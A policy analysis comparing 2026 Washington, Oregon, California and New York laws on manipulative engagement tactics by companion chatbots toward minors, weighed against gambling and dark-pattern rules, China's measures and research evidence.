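Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. This is the version the House passed before the Senate took it up, so the enacted wording may differ. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a shorter list that includes rewards. New York's second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars twelve "unsafe" features. California's new law, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is also known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in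 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

This table shows how each law treats the main tactics when the user is a minor. "Paid pleas" are requests for money that the chatbot presents as necessary to keep the relationship going.

| Tactic | Washington (House version) | Oregon | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051-B) |
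|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-back messages | Bars prompting the user to return for companionship | Not named | Push notifications off unless a parent allows them | Not named, but bars emotional appeals |
| Streaks and rewards | Not named, but bars excessive praise | Bars reward systems meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time | Not named, but bars excessive praise | Not named, but bars flattery |
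| Exit pressure | Bars simulated distress or guilt, and discouraging breaks | Bars simulated distress and attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy | Bars discouraging breaks | Not named, but bars emotional appeals |
| Simulated longing | Bars it when the user tries to leave | Bars it when the user tries to leave, and limits simulated dependence | Bars claims to be capable of emotion | Bars suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions |
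| Paid pleas | Bars them | Not named | Bars them | Not named, but bars emotional appeals |

The laws also differ in whom they protect and what happens to an operator that breaks them.

| | Washington (House version) | Oregon | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Under 18 | Minors, with no age stated | Under 18 | Under 18, plus anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked |
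| What the operator must know | That the user is a minor, unless the chatbot is directed to minors | That the user is a minor, or have reason to believe it | Must determine age or protect everyone | Must check age or protect everyone |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general and injured users | Injured users | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | Attorney general |
| Main penalty | Set by the state's Consumer Protection Act | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional | Up to $25,000 per violation |
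| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, under the state's default rule | 1 July 2027 for the main duties | 1 January 2027 |

### Messages to absent users

California has the strictest rule on win-back messages. An operator must turn push notifications off for minors, and only a parent can turn them on. If the child's account isn't linked to a parent's, the notifications must stay off. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have blocked them only during certain hours. California's default is stricter than the Gambling Commission's opt-in rule for British betting companies, which doesn't cover push notifications.

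The California default covers only that one channel. An operator could still email or text a child who has been away, and the legality of the message would depend on its wording. The chatbot may not suggest that "the child needs to return frequently", which would rule out asking for daily visits but perhaps not a single "I miss you". The ban on claiming to be capable of emotion fits that message better, although an operator might argue that missing someone is a figure of speech.

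Washington's clause bars "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship", whatever the channel. The notification telling the fictional 15-year-old that the character "has been waiting for you" is a clear example. A notification that reads only "Your 41-day streak ends at midnight" is a harder case, because it prompts the user to return without mentioning companionship. It might still count, since the eight techniques are examples of a broader category that includes anything manipulative that causes the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship.

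Oregon's law has no clause on messages to absent users. It bans guilt-inducing messages when a user has indicated a wish to end a conversation, cut down or delete their account. The ban therefore doesn't cover messages to a teenager who stays away for three days without indicating any such wish.

New York bars "emotional appeals", prompted or unprompted, and a message saying that a companion "has been waiting for you" is surely one. But the law applies to features that produce such output "during" an interaction between the user and the chatbot. An operator could argue that no interaction is under way when it messages a user who has already left the chat, or that a template written by an employee isn't the output of an AI system. The attorney general can issue regulations to enforce the law, and these would be a good place to settle both points.

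### The ban on unpredictable rewards that California dropped

The original version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". This rule would have applied to adults as well as minors.

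The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, describes the clause as an attempt to respond to the addictive nature of these interactions. It offers no experiment on rewards in companion apps. The nearest it comes to an argument about how such rewards work is a letter from California's paediatricians, who wrote that other digital products had long used "variable reward" mechanisms to increase engagement, often at the expense of mental health. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on free-speech grounds and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could use.

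By July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was interpreting the clause differently. Its *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) explains the clause as a rule against "rewards or emotional cues at unpredictable intervals", and gives unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" as an example. The bill did not mention emotional cues. An "I miss you" scheduled for exactly 72 hours into a silence is also predictable, at least to the operator. The committee seems to have wanted to ban simulated longing, and tried to read that ban into a clause about the timing of rewards.

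The clause was still in the bill at the July hearing but was gone by the time Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Both committee papers predate the change, so neither explains it. The trade groups that opposed the bill in July focused on the breadth of the definition, the cost of audits and reports, and users' right to sue, rather than on this clause. The removal doesn't show that legislators examined the evidence on variable rewards and found it weak.

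In 2026, lawmakers had another chance to ban variable or unpredictable rewards intended to increase a child's engagement. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, supported SB 1119 but asked for it to include such a ban. The final law doesn't include one.

### What Oregon's reward clause covers

Oregon requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent an AI companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" to a minor, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise". The term "variable schedule" comes from the psychology of reinforcement. Because of the words "or otherwise", the clause covers a fixed daily bonus as well as a random draw, so a court does not have to decide how unpredictable a reward must be.

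A reward system is forbidden only if it has "the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" the user spends with the companion. An operator would struggle to show that coins for the first visit of the day had any other purpose. A streak is a less certain case, because a bare count of days may not be a reward. If the app adds a badge at 30 days, or the character congratulates the user on reaching it, the streak is harder to defend.

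The purpose test could also miss some harmful patterns. If a company trains a model for engagement and the model learns to show warmth only some of the time, this may happen without anyone intending it. A court could infer the purpose from the training target, but the law doesn't require it to.

Oregon's law also has a drafting problem. It distinguishes between an "artificial intelligence companion", the system that simulates the relationship, and the "platform", the website or app people use to reach it. The rule on sexually explicit material covers both, but the reward clause mentions only the companion. An operator could argue that the clause does not cover a mystery gift on the app's home screen, because the gift comes from the platform. On that reading, the clause would apply to praise from a character but not to the coins and card draws that inspired the comparison with gambling. A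 court might well reject that reading, because the law defines the companion as a "system", but a few extra words would have avoided the argument.

None of the other three state laws names rewards, streaks or random draws. Washington and California bar excessive praise, and New York bars flattery. These clauses restrict what the chatbot writes, not features such as streak counters that the operator's staff build into the interface. Legislators have therefore written the most detailed rules for the chatbot's text, which operators find hardest to control, and have mostly left interface features unregulated, though operators could change those quickly.

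### Goodbyes

Washington and Oregon ban exit pressure in almost the same words. When a user indicates a desire to end a conversation, spend less time chatting or delete their account, both states bar the chatbot from responding with simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment. The reply "I was alone for three days. I thought you'd forgotten me" would break either rule.

Oregon's law differs slightly. It bars only "unsolicited" messages of this kind, so a chatbot may still say yes when a teenager asks, "Will you miss me?" But it also bars any other attempt to "arouse guilt or sympathy", so a court need not decide whether the chatbot was simulating an emotion.

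The rules match the experimental evidence poorly, though. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the reply that kept adults longest was "One more thing". It contains no simulated distress or appeal for sympathy, so Oregon's clause probably wouldn't cover it. The reply that both states most clearly forbid, "I exist solely for you", was the least effective.

Washington and California each have a second clause that works better because it applies whatever emotion the chatbot appeals to. Washington bars statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", and California bars discouraging a child from taking them. A chatbot that hints at a secret whenever a child tries to go to bed is discouraging a break. California's version is the safer of the two for this purpose because it doesn't require anyone to have designed the statement, and many clingy replies weren't designed by anyone.

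Oregon has another clause that could apply to simulated longing at any point in a conversation, including the start. An operator must try to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to another human, "including" statements that simulate emotional dependence on the user. It is unclear whether simulating dependence breaks this rule automatically or only when it would make someone believe the chatbot is human. Most teenagers who use a companion app know that the character is software, so the second reading might exclude many of the statements they receive.

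### Pleas for money

Washington and California also have nearly identical clauses that bar the chatbot from soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The obvious target is a character that claims it will be deleted unless the user subscribes.

The American clause plainly covers a fictional character, unlike the EU's ban on traders who plead that their job is at risk. But it is still narrow, because an app can advertise its subscription to a 15-year-old, or sell them a random card draw, as long as the chatbot doesn't make the relationship depend on the purchase.

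### New York's twelve features

Washington, Oregon and California mostly try to leave the companion in place and remove its worst habits. New York's law goes after the companionship itself. For minors, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or experiences human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
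- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session

Other clauses bar flattery, encouragement of self-harm or secrecy, and sexually explicit output. One bars output that puts user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it doesn't restrict engagement tactics in general. Another lets the attorney general ban more features if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. A streak does neither by itself, so it isn't clear that she could ban streaks.

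New York's limit on memory may have a larger effect than any of the bans on particular phrases. A chatbot that can't recall last week's argument with a parent can't build on it, and it can't remind the user how much they have been through together. California has a similar but milder rule. Memory between conversations is off by default for minors, but a parent can turn it on, and the rules are looser from age 16. A 15-year-old could still use a chatbot under either law, but New York's memory limit would leave it barely able to act as a companion.

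New York also covers far more products. Its definition includes any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT. It exempts tools such as customer-service bots and research assistants, but in most cases only if they can't respond on other topics.

The bill was even stricter in some ways when Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in January. New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have stopped a chatbot from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe itself. It would also have let injured people sue, and if a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot had contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The next version dropped both provisions. The original barred flattery only where the chatbot put it above the user's safety, but the final law bars it altogether.

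Gonzalez developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, was therefore praising a bill his own group helped develop when he called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). He may be right, and the bill is the broadest of the four, but critics already doubt that operators can tell what it forbids.

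California's final text shows New York's influence. In July, after two groups had asked for a clearer ban on simulated intimacy, committee staff suggested aligning SB 1119 with the New York bill. The enacted version bars a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The staff's detailed summary of the July bill does not list these clauses.

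### How sure must the operator be that the user is a minor?

If the fictional 15-year-old enters a false birth year and the app records their age as 19, whether any of these rules protects them depends on the state.

Washington's law probably doesn't protect minors whose age the operator doesn't know. The duties apply if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The knowledge test gives operators a reason not to ask users their age. The second test helps with apps that are obviously for children, but many companion apps present themselves as products for adults.

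Oregon's law also requires operators to act when they have "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. If a user mentions ninth grade or a maths teacher in the chat, the operator arguably has a reason, because it holds the conversation and has software that can read it. In RTM's case, the Court of Appeal rejected a similar test of what the gambling operator knew. But a user's age is much easier to infer from a conversation than a compulsion is, and a legislature can impose a test that a court would hesitate to create.

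California requires operators to determine users' ages, which avoids the question of whether an operator knew that a user was a child. The main method is a signal from the device. Starting in 2027, parents can set up a child's phone to send apps the child's age bracket, one of four, without identifying the child. Typing a false birth year into the app would then make no difference if a parent had set up the phone correctly. An operator that doesn't want to determine ages can give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that bans children must describe publicly how it keeps them out.

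New York's text is stricter than Washington's rule. An operator can provide the twelve features only if the user isn't a "covered minor" and the operator has used an approved method to establish that. Although the text defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, not knowing a user's age is no defence. Anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked gets the restricted version, including adults who refuse to be checked.

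Until the state approves particular methods of checking age, operators must use a reasonable one. They can accept a user's claim to be a minor but can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. After the check, they must delete the information in most cases.

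### Who can go to court

Oregon relies on users to enforce its act, which contains no separate penalty for the attorney general to seek. A user who loses money or property, or suffers some "other injury in fact", can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and the court can make the operator pay the user's legal fees. The fixed sum matters because it is hard to put a dollar value on the harm from a message that makes someone feel guilty for leaving. If each such message counted as a separate violation, a user could recover $10,000 for ten of them, but would still have to show an injury.

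Washington treats a breach of its companion-chatbot law as an unfair or deceptive act under its existing Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can enforce that act, and individuals can sue under it if they suffered an injury to their business or property. A teenager who paid to keep a character alive therefore has a stronger basis for suing than one who lost sleep.

Under California's new law, prosecutors can seek penalties and a child can sue for actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". SB 243 had let anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 for each one, so the new law makes private claims harder for minors, though it adds many duties. It also requires independent audits, the first by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That probably includes most of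 the specialised companion apps.

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed, just as the Gambling Commission didn't have to in the Sky Betting case. The attorney general can also ask a court to make an operator destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company whose product is a model trained on its users' conversations, such an order could be worse than a $25,000 penalty.

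### Start dates, and a gap in California

New York's restrictions start on 1 January 2027, a date set in the third version of the bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. Operators have had about nine weeks to prepare. The start date has caused some confusion because the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), the second version, would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, in late April 2027.

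Oregon's act gives no start date, so under state law it takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passed.

California's chatbot statutes will require less for minors in the first half of 2027 than they do now. SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors, such as telling them that they are talking to AI and reminding them to take breaks. The deletion has no date of its own, so under the usual California rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the stronger replacement duties don't start until 1 July. The gap looks like an oversight, and legislators could still close it. Large operators are unlikely to remove their break reminders in January only to rebuild them by July.

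### Adults, and China's different approach

The new state laws give adults little beyond notices that the chatbot isn't human and plans for responding to suicidal users. Some adults may also benefit if an operator in California or New York decides that restricting everybody is cheaper than checking ages. But a companion user in RTM's position would be no better off, because none of the four laws requires an operator to stop messaging an adult who is plainly dependent or gives users anything like self-exclusion.

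China's measures forbid operators from obstructing users who want to leave and require a reminder after two hours of use. Both rules cover adults as well as minors. A third rule bars operators from offering minors a virtual partner.

The Chinese exit rule is broader than Oregon's clause because it forbids obstructing a user's attempt to leave by any method, whether guilt, curiosity or a pop-up. Its weakness is that "obstruct" is ambiguous. A user who reads "one more thing" can still close the app, so a regulator would have to decide whether making someone want to stay counts as obstructing them.

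The two-hour reminder is less strict than California's rule for minors, which ends a session after one hour and limits daily use to two hours unless a parent changes the settings. It is slightly stricter than Oregon's rule, which requires reminders for minors to take a break at least every three hours. A reminder interrupts someone who has lost track of time, but it does little for a user who knows how late it is and doesn't want to abandon the character.

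### Did the drafters borrow from gambling or dark-pattern rules?

The new companion-chatbot laws borrow from dark-pattern law. The July 2026 version of SB 1119 barred "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning validation aimed at engagement and likely to impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". According to the committee staff's analysis, this language comes from the definition of dark patterns in California's consumer privacy act. The analysis also quotes a letter to AI companies in which 42 state attorneys general called sycophantic output a dark pattern and objected to "manipulating users to increase retention".

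The final law replaced that test with a plainer one, whether praise or flattery is "disproportionate to the context". It still uses the term "dark pattern", but only to stop operators from designing safety settings and parental controls manipulatively. For example, an operator can't hide the switch for push notifications. Separate clauses cover clingy goodbyes.

None of the four state laws mentions gambling, and neither does the Senate paper on SB 243, even though the clause it discusses could also describe a slot machine. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul presented New York's law as building on the state's act against addictive social media feeds. Washington's House instead distinguished chatbots from earlier products, finding that, "unlike social media platforms or video games", they can imitate empathy, affection and intimacy.

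British gambling products must not encourage customers to continue after they have indicated that they want to stop. Washington and Oregon now have nearly the same rule for chatbots, though the drafters appear to have arrived at it by reading complaints about companion apps. This may be why the laws are so specific about pleading and loneliness, which the complaints describe, and contain so little about daily bonuses and streaks, which a gambling regulator would have noticed first.

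## Which gambling and dark-pattern rules carry over to companion chatbots?

The case for applying a gambling rule to companion chatbots has four premises:

1. The tactic works on companion users in much the same way as it works on gamblers.
2. It harms some of those users.
3. The rule reduces that harm.
4. The rule's cost to other users is acceptable.

Dark-pattern law often relies on the simpler argument that a business should respect a customer's decision to leave or refuse an offer, even if nobody can show that ignoring the decision does harm. This argument avoids the two premises about harm, which are the hardest to establish for chatbots, but it applies only once the user has made a decision.

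### The weakest premise for each tactic

Pressuring adults to stay when they say goodbye to a chatbot works, at least briefly. The most effective message that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people for about 80 extra seconds. There is little evidence that this pressure harms adults, but a ban can rest instead on the dark-pattern argument that someone who types "I have to sleep" has already decided to go, and the chatbot is interfering with that decision.

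Harm is also the weakest part of the case for regulating win-back messages. In the trial by Rockloff and colleagues, bettors who opted out of marketing reported fewer harms. That result may not apply to companion chatbots, because a gambler who comes back usually loses money, while a companion user who comes back may just have a pleasant chat. Even heavy companion use has only a weak link to lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* linked initial use that was one standard deviation more intense to well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. A few people could be seriously harmed even when the average effect is this small, but the average isn't evidence that anyone is.

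Nobody has shown that win-back messages work on companion users, either. This gap matters less, because if the messages bring nobody back, operators lose little by not sending them.

The GitHub study found that streaks change what people do. The evidence that streaks hurt anyone is much less clear, and comes mainly from teenagers describing the pressure they feel.

The harm from paid random draws is easy to see when a player spends hundreds of dollars, but it is doubtful that rules reduce that harm. Most of the top games in Belgium kept selling loot boxes despite a ban, and monthly losses barely changed after Britain slowed down its slot games.

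Some adults want a character that misses them, and a general ban on simulated longing would take that away, so the premise about what users would lose is the weakest one here. Simulated longing also may not work, since "I exist solely for you" was the least effective farewell in the experiment. But those participants had only just met the chatbot, and the Reddit posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* suggest that attached users may react differently. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. The researchers used a language model to infer which posts came from teenagers, so they can't be sure of anyone's age.

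### Where the comparison with gambling breaks down

Companion users don't stake money on chance when they chat. If a betting company keeps 5% of what its customers stake, a message that prompts someone to place ten extra £10 bets costs that person £5 on average. A message that works therefore almost certainly costs its recipients money as a group. An extra evening with a chatbot has no built-in loss, and could leave the user better off, worse off or about the same.

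Companion chatbot users can lose time and sleep, and they often pay for a subscription too. How much the lost time harms them depends on what they would otherwise have done. A teenager who chats until 2 a.m. loses sleep, while a housebound adult who chats in the afternoon may lose nothing. Gambling rules based on the idea that more play means more harm, such as minimum spin times, therefore transfer badly. Rules that help people decide for themselves whether to come back transfer better, because they aren't based on the assumption that coming back is a mistake.

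A second difference is that companion operators generally have no licence for a regulator to withdraw. The lack of a licence matters most for duties that depend on an operator's own records, such as spotting customers in trouble. A rule against unrequested notifications needs less supervision, since anyone with a phone can check whether an operator follows it.

China has a partial substitute for a licence. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, providers must file a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must verify the filing before they list an app, and can remove apps that break the rules. However, the assessment doesn't score emotional dependence as a separate category.

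There is also no agreed way to measure harm from chatbots. Gambling researchers have the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27, with 8 or more indicating problem gambling. Chatbot researchers have several competing scales, some adapted from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) warns that someone who uses a chatbot heavily for work and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness may get similar scores.

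Even studies that start from the same scale can measure different things. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) used nine of the eleven questions from an existing scale and added a new one. It left out a question about failed attempts to cut down because another scale in the survey already covered it. A gambling regulator would probably consider that question one of the most important.

Even without an agreed scale, regulators could write rules that apply when users say things such as "I keep trying to stop", and judge the results by users' sleep, spending and time with other people. British gambling operators also set their own indicators of harm. But without a common measure, regulators will find it hard to compare operators' records or tell whether a rule has reduced serious dependence.

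Companion chatbots comfort some users, including a few who credit them with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Gambling also offers enjoyment and escape, but a companion can matter to people more personally. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit, who on average felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. These respondents were enthusiasts, but they also have the most to lose from a badly designed rule.

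Most of the rules under discussion wouldn't reduce that comfort. An app is just as comforting when it needs permission to send notifications or lets people say goodnight. The objection is much stronger against a general ban on simulated longing, because that would change how the character talks.

### Should minors get more protection, or be kept out?

Gambling regulators wrote their rules on win-back messages with adults in mind, because the law mostly bars minors from gambling. Regulators could apply that precedent to chatbots in two ways.

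One argument is that children should get at least as much protection as adults. If a bookmaker needs a 40-year-old's permission to send an email, it would be absurd to let an app tell a 13-year-old, without permission, that a character misses them. This is a good argument for a minimum standard, but it doesn't show that the adult standard is enough for children, because a lonely 13-year-old may well opt in to such messages.

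The other approach is to argue that children should be barred from companion apps, as they are from casinos. On this view, notification rules for children's companion apps make no more sense than marketing rules for children's casino accounts, because children shouldn't be using either product. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls for a ban on AI companions for everyone under 18, backed by real age verification.

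The case for excluding minors is weaker for companion chatbots than for gambling, because casino players lose money on average and chatbots have no comparable built-in harm. Children's video games are a closer precedent. Minors may play them, but the UK's Office of Fair Trading objected to characters that pressured children to spend.

Excluding children also wouldn't remove the need for other rules. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age restrictions as weakly enforced and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. A child who gets past a ban by claiming to be 19 receives the same protections as adults, so a ban would make those protections more important to children.

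### How susceptible are adolescents?

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best evidence that affectionate chatbots appeal to young adolescents. Among children aged 11 to 15 who liked at least one of the two chatbots, 67% preferred the affectionate one, 14% preferred the plain one, and the rest liked both equally.

Children who preferred the affectionate chatbot were more anxious and had worse family relationships than those who preferred the plain one. On a scale where the average young person scores 50, however, the first group was about as anxious as average, at about 51, while the second was calmer than average, at about 45. The first group's family relationships were somewhat worse than average, at about 47. This suggests that affectionate chatbots have broad appeal, and that a rule limited to visibly troubled teenagers would miss most of the children drawn to them.

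Parents may not be a strong safeguard, because 53% of them also preferred the affectionate version. A rule that lets parents switch emotional features back on would leave many children with those features.

However, the children read messages in which a chatbot said it cared and would always listen, and none in which it begged them to stay. The study supports caution about warm chatbots for young adolescents, but it can't show that making users feel guilty for leaving works better on 13-year-olds than on adults.

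### The case against bans and age checks

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues against banning children from using companion chatbots. A ban would cut young people off from support available at any hour, when more than 122 million people in the United States live in areas short of mental-health professionals. Enforcing it would require operators to check adults' ages too, so some adults would lose their anonymity and others who have no government ID would be shut out. Children would often get around the ban anyway.

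Ambrose also opposes time limits because children can evade them with a second account. Ambrose rejects comparisons with alcohol and tobacco because those products harm children whatever the brand, while chatbots differ a great deal from one another.

These objections to excluding minors are serious, but they apply much less to restricting particular tactics. A teenager who can't get a therapy appointment loses nothing if the chatbot stops pleading at bedtime. Ambrose partly agrees, saying that random rewards, better prizes for daily log-ins and similar features exploit children's inability to see that someone is manipulating them. One of the report's examples of a harmful reward is a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a child misses a day.

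Ambrose prefers parental controls. Parents would set a child's age once on the device, then adjust rewards, flattery and time limits to suit that child. This allows for differences between families, and California's new law uses a similar age signal. But parents would have to know that these tactics exist, and many don't even understand loot boxes. Ambrose also warns that some children confide in chatbots because they don't feel safe talking at home, and for them a parent may be the wrong person to control the settings. It would be simpler to have the tactics off by default, since few parents would have a good reason to turn on a character's guilt trips.

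One proposed compromise is to make chatbots seem less human to minors. ARI, an American policy group, wants chatbots to be "non-personified" by default for under-18s, meaning that they speak plainly and consistently identify themselves as non-human. An article in The Fulcrum argues that this would also cover general-purpose chatbots, which a ban on companion apps would miss.

Such a default might deprive children of some useful help. In Kim and colleagues' study, the affectionate chatbot averaged 4.29 out of 5 for helpfulness and the plain one 3.88. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and they concluded that children found the two styles equally helpful. But the difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. The current evidence justifies removing pressure tactics from minors' accounts, but not removing all warmth.

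### The candidate rules compared

| Rule | How close is the precedent? | How strong is the evidence that it reduces harm? | Changes needed for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in notifications | Close: British rules on gambling marketing | Moderate for bettors who opted out, none for companion users | Cover push notifications and ask separately for each character |
| Silence after signs of harm | Close: British rules on customers who show signs of harm | Weak: no trial has tested a rule like this | Define the signs, and let the chatbot still reply when the user opens the app |
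| Self-exclusion | Fairly close: British and Australian gambling registers | Mixed for gamblers, none for companion users | Start with single apps, and offer short breaks |
| Streak limits | Partial: EU guidelines on minors, with no gambling equivalent | Weak: removing counters changes behaviour, but nobody has measured well-being | Turn streaks off by default for minors, or count total days |
| Ban on paid random draws | Very close: loot-box rules | Weak: many companies ignored Belgium's ban | Extend game rules to companion apps and to in-app currency that users can buy |
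| No guilt at exit | Close: British standards for gambling products | Strong that exit pressure delays adults, none on lasting harm | Cover curiosity and ignored goodbyes as well as guilt |
| No simulated longing | Distant: rules on children's games and fake dating profiles | Weak | Apply it fully to minors, and for adults only to false claims, exits and requests for money |

The rule on exits carries over best, even though nobody has shown that pressuring users who try to leave does lasting harm. It protects a decision the user has already made and places almost no burden on other users, so it makes sense for adults as well as minors.

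Opt-in rules for notifications could also carry over, with users asked separately about each character. This would apply the British principle that agreeing to emails about betting doesn't mean agreeing to emails about casino games. Someone who wants a good-morning message from one character hasn't asked to hear from the others. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that Character.AI sends users emails from new characters to get them to explore more of its catalogue.

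A duty not to message users would matter most when someone is trying to cut down. In *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder*, most interviewees who had stopped gambling long ago said that marketing no longer tempted them, but one recalled relapsing during an earlier attempt to stop, partly because of direct marketing. These are a few people's memories, but they suggest that companion chatbots should stop messaging users as soon as they say they want to use the app less, without waiting for proof of serious harm.

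The evidence on self-exclusion is harder to interpret. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes one study that found fewer symptoms of problem gambling after six months, and another in which about a third of participants gambled at a venue that was supposed to exclude them. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* found that self-excluders generally report benefits, but it reached no firm conclusion because the research has methodological problems and lacks long-term evidence. People who sign up have usually decided to change, so they might have improved anyway.

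Gamblers can also switch to a company or venue that their exclusion doesn't cover. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites a survey of people who had signed lifetime exclusion agreements an average of six years earlier. Only 13% had not gambled since. This is a reason for a register that covers the whole market, which would be difficult with hundreds of companion apps.

Self-exclusion from a single app might work better for companion chatbots than for gambling, because a user can't easily find the same character and shared history in another app, whereas a gambler can place the same bet with another bookmaker. Someone who mainly wants company could still switch apps, so they may need different help from someone attached to a particular character.

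Even if all seven rules worked, they would mainly address manipulative engagement design, which is one of three layers of harm that Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) describes. The others are missing safety guardrails and damage to people's social lives.

### The 15-year-old under these rules

The fictional 15-year-old stayed away for three days, then got a notification that the character "has been waiting for you". Under an opt-in rule that covers push notifications, this message would arrive only if someone had turned such notifications on. The teenager might well have done so after six weeks of chatting most evenings. Even then, the rule against simulated longing would change the wording, perhaps to a plain reminder that the app is there.

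With streaks off by default, the user would have no midnight deadline. If the app counted total days instead, it would still show 41 after the three-day break.

Three of the rules would not apply here. The teenager hasn't asked for self-exclusion. Chatting on most evenings isn't a clear sign of harm, and staying away for three days may even be a good sign. The mystery gift is free, so a ban on paid draws wouldn't cover it, and only a separate rule on rewards for minors would.

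The exit rule would stop the last message. When the teenager says they have to sleep, the character could still say goodnight or that it enjoyed the chat, but not that it was alone for three days and thought they had forgotten it.

If a companion app records a teenager's age as 19, the teenager loses most of the protections meant for minors. They would still benefit from the opt-in and exit rules if those rules also covered adults.

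### Could a sudden stop hurt attached users?

Some users grieve when a companion changes or disappears. The best-documented case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning them. Characters that had behaved as partners now responded to advances with "let's change the subject".

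De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterwards, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The mood of the forums had not worsened in the same way a year earlier.

These figures don't measure how the typical user fared, because upset users had more reason to post. Software also identified the mental-health posts by searching for particular phrases. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental-health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, though 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. The posts are good evidence that some users were in real distress, but not that most were.

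Luka let existing users restore their old companions on 24 March. To test whether this kind of offer helps, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine an app update. Among those who imagined that it had made their companion cold, expected grief averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if they could switch back. Among those who imagined no change, it averaged 8, but rose to 16 if the company offered to restore the old version, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. These were reactions to an imagined event, but they suggest that an option to switch back reduces the distress without removing it.

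Users elsewhere have reacted similarly. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored the old model for paying users in response to a backlash, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). In July 2026 China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed their custom characters on ten days' notice. Just Security describes users mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

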